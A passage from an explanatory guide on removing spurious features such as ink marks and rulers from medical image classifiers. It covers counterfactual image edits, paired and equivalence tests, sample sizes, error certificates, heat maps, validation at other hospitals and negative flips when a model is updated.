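Alavi first trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted features: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each feature matched the animal in 95% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar images and 0% on the worst combination of animal and features. Correcting all four features raised accuracy on the worst combination to 70.9%. That is close to the accuracy possible from the animals alone, which is only about 73% because the images are small and the networks started from scratch.

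Alavi then tried every possible set of corrected features. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% were in the direction the rule predicts. When a correction removed a helpful feature while another feature still misled the network, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. The rule made one wrong prediction, that further corrections would not affect groups in which developers had already corrected every misleading feature. Accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points because the network still misjudged some of the animals themselves, and the remaining features had been helping it classify those images correctly.

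In a harder version with eight planted features, correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading, so learning to ignore some irrelevant features didn't teach the network to ignore the rest. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to rely on unknown ones. A test for the known shortcuts would not detect this.

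The losses were much smaller in a network that had already learned general visual features from everyday photographs. This test used images of birds with two misleading features, the background and a watermark. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction alone, 85.8% with the watermark correction alone and 98.2% with both. Medical models often start from similar pretrained networks, so these figures may be a better guide to how they would behave than the results for cats and dogs.

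The evidence for the rule is good but comes mostly from planted features and one author. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped formulate the claims, draft the proofs and design the experiments, which makes independent repetition more valuable than usual. The effects may also be more complicated than the rule predicts. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on correcting several associations in transformers (the type of network behind most language models), suggests that a weak misleading feature may reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, whereas in the main version of Alavi's model each weight is independent of the others.

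### Counterexamples that damage the lesion

Correcting only one feature is risky, but so is editing all of them, because every edit can go wrong. For example, an image generator meant to erase a ruler beside a melanoma might also smooth the lesion until it looks benign. Because the image is still labeled "melanoma", training on it lowers the weight on the lesion's appearance, which is the one feature the model should use.

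Alavi calculates how many such images a model can tolerate. Let *p* be the share of training images in which the lesion's appearance points to the right diagnosis, and let *R* be the sum of the uncorrected weights. The model stays right on every combination of features as long as the share of damaged images is below

*δ** = (*p* − *σ*(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1)

where *σ* is the earlier function that turns a score into a probability. In the example *p* is 0.88. If developers neutralise only the ruler, *R* is 1.5 and the tolerance is about 8%. If they neutralise the ink as well, *R* is 0 and the tolerance rises to 50%. If they neutralise only the ink, the formula gives a negative number, because even perfect edits are not enough.

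These figures assume that half of the lesions are melanomas. When melanomas are rarer, every score starts lower, and the tolerance shrinks. If one lesion in five is a melanoma, the tolerance falls from 50% to about 11%, even after both corrections. A lower decision threshold would recover some of the lost tolerance.

In an extreme case, one damaged image can make a network ignore the lesion and rely on the ink. Suppose developers have corrected for the ruler, but an edit has made one marked melanoma look benign without changing its label. In every other training image, both the lesion's appearance and the ink match the diagnosis perfectly. The damaged image is now indistinguishable from a marked benign mole labeled melanoma. A network that trains until it fits every image has to classify it as melanoma, so it will also classify real marked benign moles as melanomas. Under a mild condition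 on the other images, the weight on the lesion eventually falls to zero. In a simulation with 1,000 images, one damaged image reduced worst-group accuracy to 0% after 873 training steps.

The usual safeguards prevent this collapse. Penalizing large weights restores some tolerance, as does stopping training before the network fits every image. A single real counterexample, such as a benign mole with ink, also keeps the weight on the lesion above zero, though perhaps not high enough.

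Deep networks showed the same weakness, but less abruptly. With the bird photographs, Alavi simulated bad edits by pasting in a bird of the wrong type and keeping the old label. When Alavi corrected only for the background, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Correcting for both features let the network withstand more bad edits, as the formula predicts. But the limits Alavi calculated in advance, 10% and 50%, were too high. Adjusting for the smaller number of waterbirds gives 3% and 21%, which match the results, though Alavi derived this adjustment after seeing them. On the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, with no clear threshold.

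Flawed examples don't always do measurable harm. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) trained a model to match pictures with captions, using generated pairs. Keeping only the pairs that human annotators had labelled correctly made little difference to the results. Filtering also left fewer examples, which may have offset the benefit of removing errors. The errors also may not have favoured any particular misleading feature.

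### Checking the edits

Developers can't inspect thousands of edited images by hand, so they may use a second model to check that each edit left the object alone. Alavi found that such checks can fail badly. One popular image editor redrew the object in at least three quarters of its edits. Among the edits that the checking model accepted, between 39% and 81% had altered the object, depending on the dataset. Restricting edits to the area outside the object's outline reduced such alterations to almost zero. For moles, developers could similarly outline the lesion and protect it from editing.

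Alavi's method also audits a sample of 50 accepted edits of each type, and discards the type if too many could be bad. (The audit supplies one term of a formal bound on the model's error.) Without the audit, worst-group accuracy on the birds fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. Even if all 50 edits are good, as many as 5.8% of the edits of that type could be bad, which is more than the 3% that the network tolerated with only the background corrected. Ruling out more than 3% would take a sample of about 100 edits, all of them good.

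The table gives worst-group accuracy. As with the Waterbirds images earlier, generated edits that left the object intact still worked less well than exact edits, which were possible only for images that researchers had assembled from separate parts.

| Task, and the misleading features | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background and watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
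| Type of car; background and object | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| Blond hair; sex | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Breed of dog; location, one-to-one version | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Breed of dog; location, many-to-many version | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

The generated edits never changed the watermark on the birds. On the cars, they produced another Whac-a-Mole effect. In one set of runs, the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong object shrank from 10 points to 3, while the drop caused by a wrong background grew from 8 points to 12. The generator had repainted the area around the car, which removed or replaced the second object, but the new background was often of the same type as the old one. For hair colour, the system selected beards for editing in one run and selected nothing in the other two. The beard edits may have also altered the hair, though Alavi didn't test this.

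### Edits that change too little

The edits so far were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. In language research, people often change as few words as possible to make the right answer change. One common task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. If the first says that two children are eating pizza, then "The two children are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first. Because everything else stays the same, the model should learn which words matter.

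Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show why training on edited examples can fail. If every edit changes a verb, the model learns to rely only on verbs and misses the change from "two children" to "three children". A valid feature that nobody edits looks just like an irrelevant one. In their linear model, training on edited data can give worse results than training without it, unless the edits cover most of the valid evidence (about 77% by their measure). An image generator that always turned melanomas into benign moles by evening out their colour could cause the same problem, because the diagnostic model would learn to rely on colour and neglect the border.

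They tested this by training a real language model on 1,400 examples at a time, either ordinary ones or pairs of original and edited sentences. Training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation. Training on broader edits, which replace whole phrases, carried over better to other types of edit. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, training on edits that replace single words helped with every other type they tested.

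The edited sentences also strengthened an existing wrong association. People often create a contradiction by adding "not", so negation words predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the original. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on sentences that contain a negation word but no contradiction. Unlike in the example with ink and rulers, the training data had become more misleading.

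Varying the edits helped more than adding edited examples. When Joshi and He kept the total at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on a different collection of text rose. Beyond about 2,000 examples, though, ordinary data did better than edited data. Huang, Liu and Bowman had already found that edited sentences helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made a model less robust (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, 2020).

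Later work supports the case for variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, rather than make minimal changes. In most tests on other kinds of text, training on these rewrites worked better than training on minimal edits by people, although the human edits worked better on test reviews that people had edited. In Alavi's text experiment, training on all 12 types of rewriting gave 64.7% accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentences, against 62.8% for types that the system selected itself and 59.0% for ordinary training. For a mole classifier, this suggests varying the ink, rulers, dark corners and patches together, as long as the edits don't change the lesion.

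## How can you tell whether the model still uses the feature?

The most direct test is to have the model score the same lesions with and without ink, using enough lesions to rule out any effect that would matter in the clinic. Developers should repeat this with inks they didn't use in retraining, because the model may have learned to ignore only the familiar ones. Comparing accuracy across the four groups is a weaker test, but it needs no special photographs, and for features such as chest drains it may be the only test possible on real images.

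### Accuracy in each of the four groups

At the threshold the clinic will use, developers count how many melanomas the model detects and how many benign moles it classifies as benign, with separate counts for marked and unmarked lesions. A single average is not enough, because test images often contain the same wrong associations as the training images, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out.

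The weakness of this test is that the groups contain different lesions. If a retrained model correctly classifies 85% of unmarked moles as benign but only 75% of marked ones, the ink may still be raising its scores, or doctors may have marked the benign moles that looked most like melanoma. Equal figures can also mislead if the marked moles happened to be easier to classify.

A feature can also lower a model's accuracy when the model doesn't treat it as evidence for either diagnosis. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) included a comparison network trained on images without the planted features. This network could not have learned to associate the features with a diagnosis, but it still did significantly worse on test images that contained them. A drop in accuracy on images with the feature therefore doesn't prove that a retrained model still uses the old association.

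### Scoring the same lesion twice

The paired test avoids the first problem because it compares each lesion with itself. Testers photograph the lesion, mark the skin, and photograph it again with the same camera and lighting. They can't do this with chest drains, because a working drain also re-expands the lung. Instead, they have to edit the drain into or out of the X-ray.

Two numbers summarise the results:

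change rate = pairs in which the diagnosis changes / all pairs

mean shift = average of (*z* with ink − *z* without ink)

where *z* is again the model's score. In Winkler's first study, ink turned at least 41 of 107 benign moles into false alarms, a change rate of at least 38%.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a one-way version called the spurious score. Among images that the model doesn't assign to the class linked with the feature, the score is the percentage that move into that class when the feature is added. For Winkler's network it is between 46% and 64%, because between 41 and 58 of the 90 moles it cleared without ink became false alarms with ink. The paper calls a model "normal" if the score is below 10%. That is reasonable for sorting models in an experiment, but in a clinic it could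 mean a false alarm for nearly one in ten marked moles that the model would otherwise have cleared.

The change rate can miss an association that the mean shift reveals. If ink raises a mole's score from −4 to −2, the diagnosis stays benign at a threshold of 0, but the same increase would push a slightly more suspicious mole over the threshold. The change rate can also miss misleading features when the model uses several at once. In an example from Alavi, the lesion contributes 1 to the score and two misleading features contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing either feature lowers the total to 1, which leaves the answer unchanged, but reversing both lowers it to −0.6 and makes the answer wrong. In the experiment with eight planted features, a test based on changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight.

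The mean shift can be zero even when the model still uses the ink, for example if ink adds 1 to half of the scores and subtracts 1 from the other half. Developers should also report the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, and give separate figures for melanomas and benign moles. They still need the ordinary mean, because a negative value is a sign of over-correction.

Any two photographs of a mole will get slightly different scores, so the test needs a control. The obvious one is a second unmarked photograph, taken after the camera has been lifted and put back. The choice of control matters. Alavi first compared suspected features with trivial changes to the image, and the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one land background with another. With the placebo edits as the control, the test made no such errors.

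### A difference that is not significant

A tester who finds no statistically significant difference between the scores with and without ink can't conclude from that alone that the ink effect has gone. The effect may be negligible, or the test may have been too small or too noisy to detect it. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes drawing that conclusion as one of the most widespread misreadings in science. Similarly, the difference between the sexes stopped being significant once Olesen's group had evened out the drains, but that result alone doesn't establish how large a difference could remain.

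Equivalence testing asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. It works as follows:

1. Before the test, the developers choose the largest shift they would accept in either direction.
2. One test asks whether the true shift could be at or above the upper bound.
3. A second test asks whether it could be at or below the lower bound.
4. If both tests reject those possibilities at the 5% level, the developers may conclude that any remaining shift is too small to matter.

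This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds. In the table, the bounds are −0.3 and +0.3. Shifts of that size would move a probability of 50% to about 43% or 57%. In all three invented tests, the mean shift is 0.1 and the standard deviation between lesions is 1.

| Pairs | Ordinary test | 90% interval for the mean shift | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
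| 23 | Not significant (*p* = 0.64) | −0.26 to 0.46 | Undecided |
| 107 | Not significant (*p* = 0.30) | −0.06 to 0.26 | Too small to matter |
| 1,000 | Significant (*p* = 0.002) | 0.05 to 0.15 | Real, but too small to matter |

A careless tester would report "no difference" after either of the first two tests, but only the second supports something close to that claim. The third test detects a real effect that the developers had already decided to tolerate.

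A developer who picks the equivalence bounds after seeing the data can make almost any model pass. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting them in advance. Tomek and colleagues suggest identifying the smallest result that would change clinical practice. For ink, the bounds could depend on how many extra biopsies or missed melanomas a clinic would accept.

Ink can change some patients' scores a lot even when the mean shift is small. If the shifts have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, ink would raise the score of about one lesion in 35 by more than 2. The change rate therefore needs its own limit.

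### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the retrained model gives the same diagnosis for all 107 of Winkler's benign moles with and without ink. The true change rate could still be above zero. If it is *r*, the chance of seeing no change in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives this formula for small trials in which no patient has a side effect. For 107 pairs, the limit is 2.8%. A clinic that photographs 5,000 marked benign moles a year could still see up to about 140 diagnoses change because of the ink.

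A simpler version is the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a side effect of interest never occurred in the trials.

| Result | One-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|
| No changed diagnosis in 107 pairs | Change rate up to 2.8% |
| No changed diagnosis in 299 pairs | Change rate up to 1% |
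| No miss among 23 melanomas | Sensitivity as low as 88% |
| No miss among 149 melanomas | Sensitivity as low as 98% |

Many medical papers report two-sided intervals instead, which are a little wider. For 23 melanomas out of 23, the common Wilson method gives a lower limit of about 86%.

The same problem arises with real products. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that the second version of DERM, a system for assessing skin lesions, caught all 58 melanomas at one site and all 18 at another. The lower confidence limits were 93.8% and 82.4%. The first version had caught 133 of 140 melanomas (95%) at the first site, so catching all 18 at the other site doesn't show that the second version is as good as the first.

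Requiring the model to catch 149 melanomas without a miss is demanding, and it also counts misses that the ink didn't cause, since a model may miss a melanoma that looks harmless whether or not it is marked. To isolate the effect of the ink, testers can count only the melanomas that the model catches unmarked and misses marked. The same formula applies, so if the model catches 149 melanomas unmarked and catches all of them again when marked, that would put the rate of misses caused by ink below 2%. If one in ten photographed lesions is a melanoma, a clinic would have to photograph about 1,500 lesions before and after marking to find 149.

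These are minimum sizes because they assume that no diagnosis changes. With one changed diagnosis, developers need about 473 pairs instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%. Even a model with a true change rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 pairs without a change. Developers who expect a few changes should plan a larger test that allows for them, instead of adding pairs until the result looks good.

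The pairs also have to be independent. Photographing 50 moles on each of six patients gives 300 pairs, but they cover at most six skin types and perhaps only one pen. Pairs made by marking one mole with six inks aren't independent either, because they all show the same mole.

### Inks and rulers the model has not seen

A model may pass the paired test only because the test ink matches the ink in its retraining images. A ruler's design can also matter, as it did in Winkler's second study. Developers should therefore reserve some inks, pens, rulers and cameras for the final test.

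For a claim about new designs, the sample size is the number of designs. If a model handles six unseen ruler designs without trouble, then by the formula above, up to 39% of all ruler designs could still cause trouble, even if testers tried each of the six on thousands of moles. That figure assumes the six are a random sample. Designs from the most common manufacturers might cover most of what a clinic will use, but a few designs can't support a claim about rulers in general.

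Edited images raise the same concern, because the model may respond to the editor's style. Cooke and colleagues used their generator both to retrain a chest X-ray model and to test it. On the edited X-rays, retraining corrected most of the wrong associations, though the model still predicted pneumonia too often when the generator had added a lung mass. These results would be more convincing if a different editing method had produced the test images. On real X-rays, the gains in AUC were especially large (3–19%) on the collection that supplied the retraining images and the one used to train the underlying generator. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, models trained on much larger datasets did better than the retrained model.

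### A bound on the error after editing

Alavi combines the change rate with the model's ordinary error rate to give a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the error when a feature changes. For one type of edit, such as adding or removing ink at random, the limit is

*e* + *ε*₁ + (*c* + *ε*₂) / (1 − *b*)

The example assumes 1,000 ordinary images, 1,000 edited ones and 95% confidence.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
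|---|---|---|
| *e* | Error rate on ordinary labelled images | 10% |
| *ε*₁ | Allowance for chance in measuring *e* | 4.5% |
| *c* | Change rate on edits that passed an automatic check | 1% |
| *ε*₂ | Allowance for chance in measuring *c* | 4.5% |
| *b* | Highest plausible share of bad edits, after an audit of 300 finds none | 1.4% |

The limit comes to about 20%. It is a sum because, if an edit does not change the true diagnosis, the model can be wrong about the edited image only if it was wrong about the original or if the edit changed its answer. Dividing by 1 − *b* corrects for bad edits, which might leave the answer unchanged and so make the change rate look too low.

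Each allowance is √(ln(1/*β*)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of images and *β* is that term's share of the permitted 5% risk of error, here a third. With 10,000 images of each kind, the allowances shrink to 1.4% and the limit falls to about 14%. With several types of edit, the certificate uses the type with the largest final term and divides the risk among more measurements.

The measured error stayed within the certified limit in all of Alavi's tests, but the limit was loose. On the bird photographs, the limits were 7.8–8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6–1.8%. On the cats and dogs with four planted features, the average limit was 40% and the measured error was 27%.

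The certificate also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The developers can't reuse images from retraining or from the search for wrong associations. The good edits that pass the automatic check must also be a fair sample of all cases. In an extreme example, the check accepts only edits of images that the model already gets wrong, and the edits never change its answer. The model is then wrong about every accepted image, but the error rate on the certificate is little higher than the model's ordinary error rate.

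Even when these conditions hold, the certificate doesn't cover features that nobody edited, or combinations such as ink and a ruler together if the developers edited each one separately. It also doesn't limit the error in each of the four groups. If 10% of lesions are melanomas and half of all edited images show ink, melanomas with ink make up 5% of the images, so a model could miss every one of them and still meet a 14% limit on overall error.

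Collecting more data of the same kind can't fill all of these gaps. If dark pigment and ink both accompany melanoma in a clinic's records, the records alone don't show which is the real sign. Alavi proves that, on cases where two such features conflict, a model's accuracies under the two interpretations add up to 100%. Someone who knows medicine has to decide that the pigment is the real sign.

### What heat maps can add

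Heat maps might reveal features that nobody thought to edit. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. They trained some models to rely on the planted feature and others to ignore it, then measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the feature. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, and unrelated images score close to 0.

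On hand X-rays with a tag, four heat-map methods scored 0.65–0.81 for the model that relied on the tag, but still scored 0.46–0.61 for a model that ignored it. A heat map can therefore highlight the tag after a successful correction and make the developers think the correction failed. When the model relied on the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it. A model's use of differences in focus or lighting between clinics could go unnoticed in the same way.

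People didn't do much better with the heat maps. Adebayo's group asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. For a model that relied on a planted feature, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with a heat map. Warning participants about possible misleading features left the heat-map rating at 3. The median fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a feature the user names and so can't search for an unknown one.

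*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown features after all, and proposes a common score for comparing the methods. Later evidence from hospitals is discouraging for the related task of warning doctors about individual errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

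The heat maps' concentration on the chest hardly separated correct positive findings from false alarms at the original hospital, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.52. The distance of the model's score from the threshold separated them better, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the heat-map measure to a detector based on the model's confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. For one network, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer errors in Hanoi.

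This measure wouldn't have been suited to detecting reliance on chest drains, since a drain lies within the chest. The study does show that a sensible-looking heat map is poor evidence that a particular diagnosis is right.

Heat maps are more useful for suggesting what to test than for settling whether the model uses a feature. Winkler's group used them this way, alongside photographs with and without ink. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) similarly tests whether the regions marked by its maps affect performance, by intervening on those regions inside a trained network.

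### Does the correction hold at another hospital?

Testing on patients from another hospital brings in features that the developers never thought of. The largest study of this kind concerns age, sex and race, which a model can infer from an X-ray and use as misleading features. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They compared ordinary training with several corrections, including group DRO and adversarial removal, and measured the "fairness gap", usually the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients that the model missed.

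With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was about 20 percentage points in diagnosing an enlarged heart. The corrections could close this gap on new X-rays from the same hospital without much loss of overall performance. When the researchers tested the models on five other X-ray collections, overall performance carried over well but fairness did not. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps were only weakly related.

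These results don't prove that the corrected association came back. The study had no true paired test, because nobody can X-ray the same patient at a different age or as a different sex. Moving a model to a new hospital can also harm one group more than another for other reasons. For example, one uncorrected model trained at Stanford wrongly declared men and women healthy at nearly the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

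The study also compared ways to choose a model before using it elsewhere. Averaged over 42 test settings, models whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race had smaller gaps at the new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal did best.

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) also found that a correction helped only a little on tissue slides from new hospitals. Its models learned to recognise tumours from three hospitals' slides, where differences in staining and scanners were associated with the diagnosis. The corrected model was 95.4% accurate on slides from those hospitals. On slides from two others, it was 83.3% accurate, 1.6 points better than ordinary training. The correction may have missed part of the association, or the new slides may have been harder for other reasons.

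A decision threshold can fail at a new hospital even when the model still ranks patients well. At Stanford, one of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested had an AUC above 0.82 for fluid in the lungs, but its sensitivity fell to under 1%, from 42% at the original hospital. A paired test at that threshold would have shown hardly any changed diagnoses, because the network almost never reported the condition. Testers at a new hospital therefore need to check sensitivity before they treat a low change rate as evidence that the correction held.

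In Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the MIT study's lead authors, advises hospitals to evaluate outside models thoroughly on their own data. To check whether a model still uses ink, a clinic could photograph its patients' lesions before and after marking them, using its own pens and camera. To show that marking changes the diagnosis for fewer than 1% of benign moles, it would need to test about 300 and find no changes, however many image pairs the manufacturer had tested elsewhere.

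## How do you check that the update made nothing else worse?

Developers run the old and new versions on the same cases and count those that the old version diagnosed correctly and the new one gets wrong. They need separate counts for melanomas and for each group of patients, because a rise in average accuracy can hide losses in any of them. Tests before release will still miss some problems, so clinics also have to keep checking the new version's diagnoses after release.

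### Correct diagnoses that disappear

Suppose a manufacturer retrains its mole classifier to ignore ink, then tests both versions on 1,000 lesions.

| | Melanomas | Benign lesions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 84 | 700 | 784 |
| Only the old version right | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Only the new version right | 7 | 74 | 81 |
| Both versions wrong | 3 | 106 | 109 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

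Accuracy rises from 81.0% to 86.5%, sensitivity from 90% to 91%, and specificity from 80% to 86%. But the new version misses six melanomas that the old one caught.

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, here 2.6%. The positive flip rate, the share of all cases that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, is 8.1%. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two rates, 5.5 points. An update with no negative flips and a positive flip rate of 5.5% would have produced the same gain.

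A model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The relative rate is the flip rate divided by the rate we would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In the example, it is 24% for all lesions but 74% for melanomas, so the two versions misclassify largely different melanomas. The melanoma figure is rough because it is based on only 13 flips.

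Retraining causes negative flips even when the training images stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on a large set of everyday photographs, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would produce about 5.2% negative flips and no gain in accuracy. Developers can measure this background rate for their own model by retraining it once on the old images with a new random start. If the update produces many more negative flips than this, the new images or the new weighting probably caused the excess.

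Updates that improve a model only slightly may be the most likely to make something else worse. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to language models, found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. A correction for ink is often this kind of update, because it changes average performance little if few lesions have ink beside them. The study used text tasks, so its finding may not apply to images.

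Some negative flips come from the correction itself. The network in Winkler's first study caught one melanoma only when it was marked, so a perfectly corrected network would miss it at the same threshold, even with the marking. Developers shouldn't reject the correction for this reason, but they should check whether the corrected network would catch the melanoma from its appearance alone at a lower threshold.

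### Training the new version to keep what the old one got right

Developers can reduce negative flips during retraining. The method that Yan and colleagues propose, focal distillation, adds a penalty when the new version's scores move away from the old version's:

loss = diagnosis error + (*α* + *βc*) × distance between the two versions' scores

Here *c* is 1 if the old version got the image right and 0 otherwise, so *β* sets the extra weight on images the old version got right. When they retrained a small network on the same everyday photographs, the negative flip rate fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed close to 30%. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the negative flip rate to 1.7% and lowered the error rate, but the combined model had about 16 times as many weights.

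The old version classified some marked melanomas correctly because of the ink, so a penalty that makes the new version copy the old scores on those images would teach it to use the ink again. Developers could apply the penalty only to unmarked lesions, but they would still need to check the marked ones for flips.

Negative flips remain a research problem. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that reduces them by preserving how clearly the old model separated the classes it already knew, but it requires training an extra reference model and tuning the strength of the effect. This method, too, was tested on everyday images, so a manufacturer of medical software would have to test it from scratch.

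### What to compare

| Compare old and new on | Possible hidden loss |
|---|---|
| Melanomas with ink | More misses because of over-correction |
| Each type of lesion | More misses of a rare cancer, outweighed by gains on common moles |
| Skin tone, age and part of the body | Worse results for patients who are rare in the new training images |
| Each clinic and camera | Reliance on the equipment that produced the counterexamples |
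| Calibration, with and without ink | Probabilities that no longer match the actual share of melanomas |
| Share of lesions flagged at the new threshold | More biopsies, or more missed cancers |
| Rulers, coloured patches and dark corners | Stronger effects from other wrong associations |

To check calibration, developers sort the lesions into bands by predicted probability. Among lesions with predictions of around 20%, about one in five should be melanomas. Developers should check marked and unmarked lesions separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the two groups are combined.

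Some groups will be too small to compare. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study of Moleanalyzer pro in Australia. Most of the 325 participants had skin types I to III on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from palest to darkest, and only one had type IV. Running the old and updated versions on every lesion in that study would not show whether the update had harmed patients with dark skin, so the manufacturer should report that group as untested.

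Thresholds need the same attention. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors from Siemens Healthineers, examined a pre-commercial chest X-ray system. At the developer's default threshold for fluid around the lungs, sensitivity was 76.3% for inpatients but 46.8% for outpatients. An update that lowered every score slightly could therefore do much more harm in one group than in the other.

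This system's developers had also changed its training data to counter the association between chest drains and collapsed lung. They added hand-annotated X-rays of patients lying on their backs, and Rudolph and colleagues report that this helped reduce the error. But the main article doesn't compare versions trained with and without those images, or give separate results for patients with and without drains, and all its test X-rays show upright patients. We therefore can't tell from the study how much the change helped, or whether it made anything else worse.

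The test also could not show whether an update had made the system worse at detecting collapsed lungs in outpatients. At the default threshold, sensitivity for these patients was 80%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% to 100% because an expert had found only about five cases among 200 outpatient X-rays. A test this small could easily miss a change that halved the system's true sensitivity.

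### How much worse is acceptable?

As in the equivalence test for ink, developers set the limit before they see the results. They need only one limit here, because an improvement in sensitivity is not a problem. This limit, called the non-inferiority margin, is the largest loss in performance they would accept. The new version passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its change in performance is above the negative of that margin.

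In the opening example, the new version gains seven melanomas and loses six, so sensitivity rises by 1 point. The standard error of that change is

√(6 + 7 − (7 − 6)²/100) / 100 = 3.6 points

and the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 1 − 1.645 × 3.6, or −4.9 points. The update would just pass with a margin of 5 points and would fail with a margin of 3. If it had gained three melanomas and lost two, sensitivity would have risen by the same 1 point, but the lower limit would be about −2.7. Fewer flips make it easier to show that an update is safe, even when the average is the same.

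In a group of clinics that photographs 1,000 melanomas a year, a 5-point margin on sensitivity could allow up to 50 more misses. For an update meant to reduce false alarms from ink, a reasonable rule would require better specificity on marked moles and allow only a very small loss of sensitivity anywhere. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, use a rule of this form, in which an update has to improve at least one measure and stay within the margin on all the others.

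The more groups developers test, the more likely a good update is to fail at least one test. Suppose they look for harm in 20 independent groups, each at the 5% level, and the update has harmed none of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they instead required proof of non-inferiority in every group, an update with a 90% chance of passing in each group would have a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of passing in all 20.

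A practical compromise is to choose in advance a few groups where a loss would be most dangerous, such as marked melanomas and invasive melanomas, and require the update to pass in each. Developers can treat an apparent loss in any other group as a reason to test again on new cases. They shouldn't dismiss it as chance just because they made many comparisons, since a real loss in a small group would look much the same as a chance one.

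### When doctors have learned the old model's habits

An update can make a model more accurate and still lead to worse decisions if it introduces errors on cases where clinicians have learned to trust the model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable, so she no longer checks them. The developer then releases an update that raises accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients.

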